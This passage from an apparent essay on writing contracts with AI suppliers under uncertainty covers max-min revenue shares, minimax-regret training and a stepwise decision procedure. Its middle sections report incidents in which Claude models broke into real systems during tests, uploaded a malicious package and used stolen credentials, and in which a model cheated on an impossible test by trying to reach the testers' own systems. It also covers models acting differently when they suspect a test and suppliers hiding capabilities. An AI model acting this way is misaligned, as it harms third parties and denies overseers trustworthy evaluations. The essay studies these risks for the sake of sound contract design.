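In experiments with small grid worlds, standard training produced the wrong goal. Methods in which a second program searches for high-regret situations produced it less often. The more advanced of these methods did best, though they didn't always find a policy with minimal regret. The minimax-regret guarantee requires that developers can create the rare situations during training and that the reward is still correct in them, and developers may lack either. If the reward also favors going to the corner when the cheese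 is elsewhere, minimizing regret against that reward won't help.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses a max-min rule to describe how an AI system might make decisions. Its learning agents face an environment too complex for them to model correctly, so they judge a policy by its lowest expected payoff over a set of probability distributions. Applying the theory to how someone should pay or reward such a system would be a further step.

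### Whether AI systems behave like opponents

We can compare the claim that nobody chose the technology to hurt the principal with what AI systems have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

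Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, since the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often once clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attacks.

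*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines a separate incident with Mythos 5. The researchers found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI also describes a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems.

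These models behaved much more like Carroll's agent than like Nature. They looked for whatever would complete the task, and the harm to others was a side effect. This supports the argument from the agent's own optimization, but the incidents also show a weakness in priors. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't lead it to foresee the incidents, because none included an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within its limits. A principal who built her prior from those tests would have had little reason to give such actions any weight.

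Apart from a hostile technology, the principal faces the risk that the technology she observes depends on whether the system thinks someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic does little to estimate the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behavior.

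For the contract problem, it matters which way a test misleads. If a system conceals an ability, the principal's list of known actions is incomplete, but her guarantee still holds. For example, if the agent hides a free action that produces 70 and she offers a share of 0.40, she earns 42. Had she known about the action, she could have paid nothing and kept all 70, so the concealment costs her 28, but she still earns more than her guarantee of 36. If she instead takes the test as proof that the technology is T1 and offers 0.16, she can earn less than 36. An agent with a hidden free action that produces only 20 would take it, leaving her with 16.8.

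The guarantee is weaker if a system performs better in tests than in ordinary use. If the known action produces 100 in tests but 80 in ordinary use, a share of 0.40 guarantees the principal only 24. She should therefore base the known technology on work she has seen under normal conditions.

### Suppliers who plan around the contract

An AI company can decide what to build or disclose with the customer's contract in mind, so its technology may depend on her choices. Deng and Li study an agent that discloses only some of its actions to a principal who believes the list is complete. They also describe a related model in which the agent can commit to any technology before the principal writes the contract. The agent's best choice gives each side $1/e$, or about 37%, of the highest possible output.

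The supplier reaches this result by making high output look expensive, so that the principal has to offer a large share. For example, it could arrange to produce any output $e$ between 36.8 and 100 at a cost of $e - 36.8 - 36.8\ln(e/36.8)$. The principal can then earn at most 36.8. If she offers a share of 0.63, the supplier produces 100 and also gets 36.8. This cost function has the same form as the one that was hardest for a principal who could use lotteries, but here the supplier chooses it to benefit itself, not to hurt her.

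The strategy works only because she fits the contract to the technology. If she commits to a share of 0.40 beforehand, an inefficient technology only hurts the supplier. A supplier that could build any technology with an output of up to 100 would then choose one that produces 100 at no cost, and she would earn 60. This inference from the model favors a fixed share over a tailored one when the supplier can see how she sets her terms.

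### A decision procedure

1. **Check that there is a contract problem.** If the principal can cheaply verify which model the supplier runs, she should pay for that. If the supplier will pay a fixed fee to run the project, she should sell it. A developer designing a training reward doesn't need to choose a share. She should train for minimax regret if she can create the rare situations that matter and score them correctly.

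2. **Compute the guarantee.** The principal lists only actions she has seen in ordinary use and picks the one with the largest $\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c}$. A share of $\sqrt{c/E}$ then gives the best guarantee, which is 36 at a share of 0.40 in the running example.

3. **Decide how much of the guarantee to keep.** Insisting on 90% of it still allows any share from about 0.30 to 0.54. If she can't survive a payoff below the full guarantee, she stays at 0.40. She should draw the share at random only if the result can't affect which technology she faces and she can tolerate a bad draw.

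4. **Choose a share within that range.** If she has evidence about shortcuts as well as breakthroughs, she uses a prior. All three priors in the running example lead to 0.32. If she has no such evidence and mainly fears missing a breakthrough, she can move up to 0.46. Otherwise she stays near 0.40.

5. **Fix the share for a short term, then recompute it.** If the cost of the known action falls from 16 to 8, the max-min share drops to 0.28 and the guarantee rises to 51. She should announce in advance when she will revise the terms, and base the revision on published costs or prices where she can, so that the supplier has less to gain by hiding what it can do.
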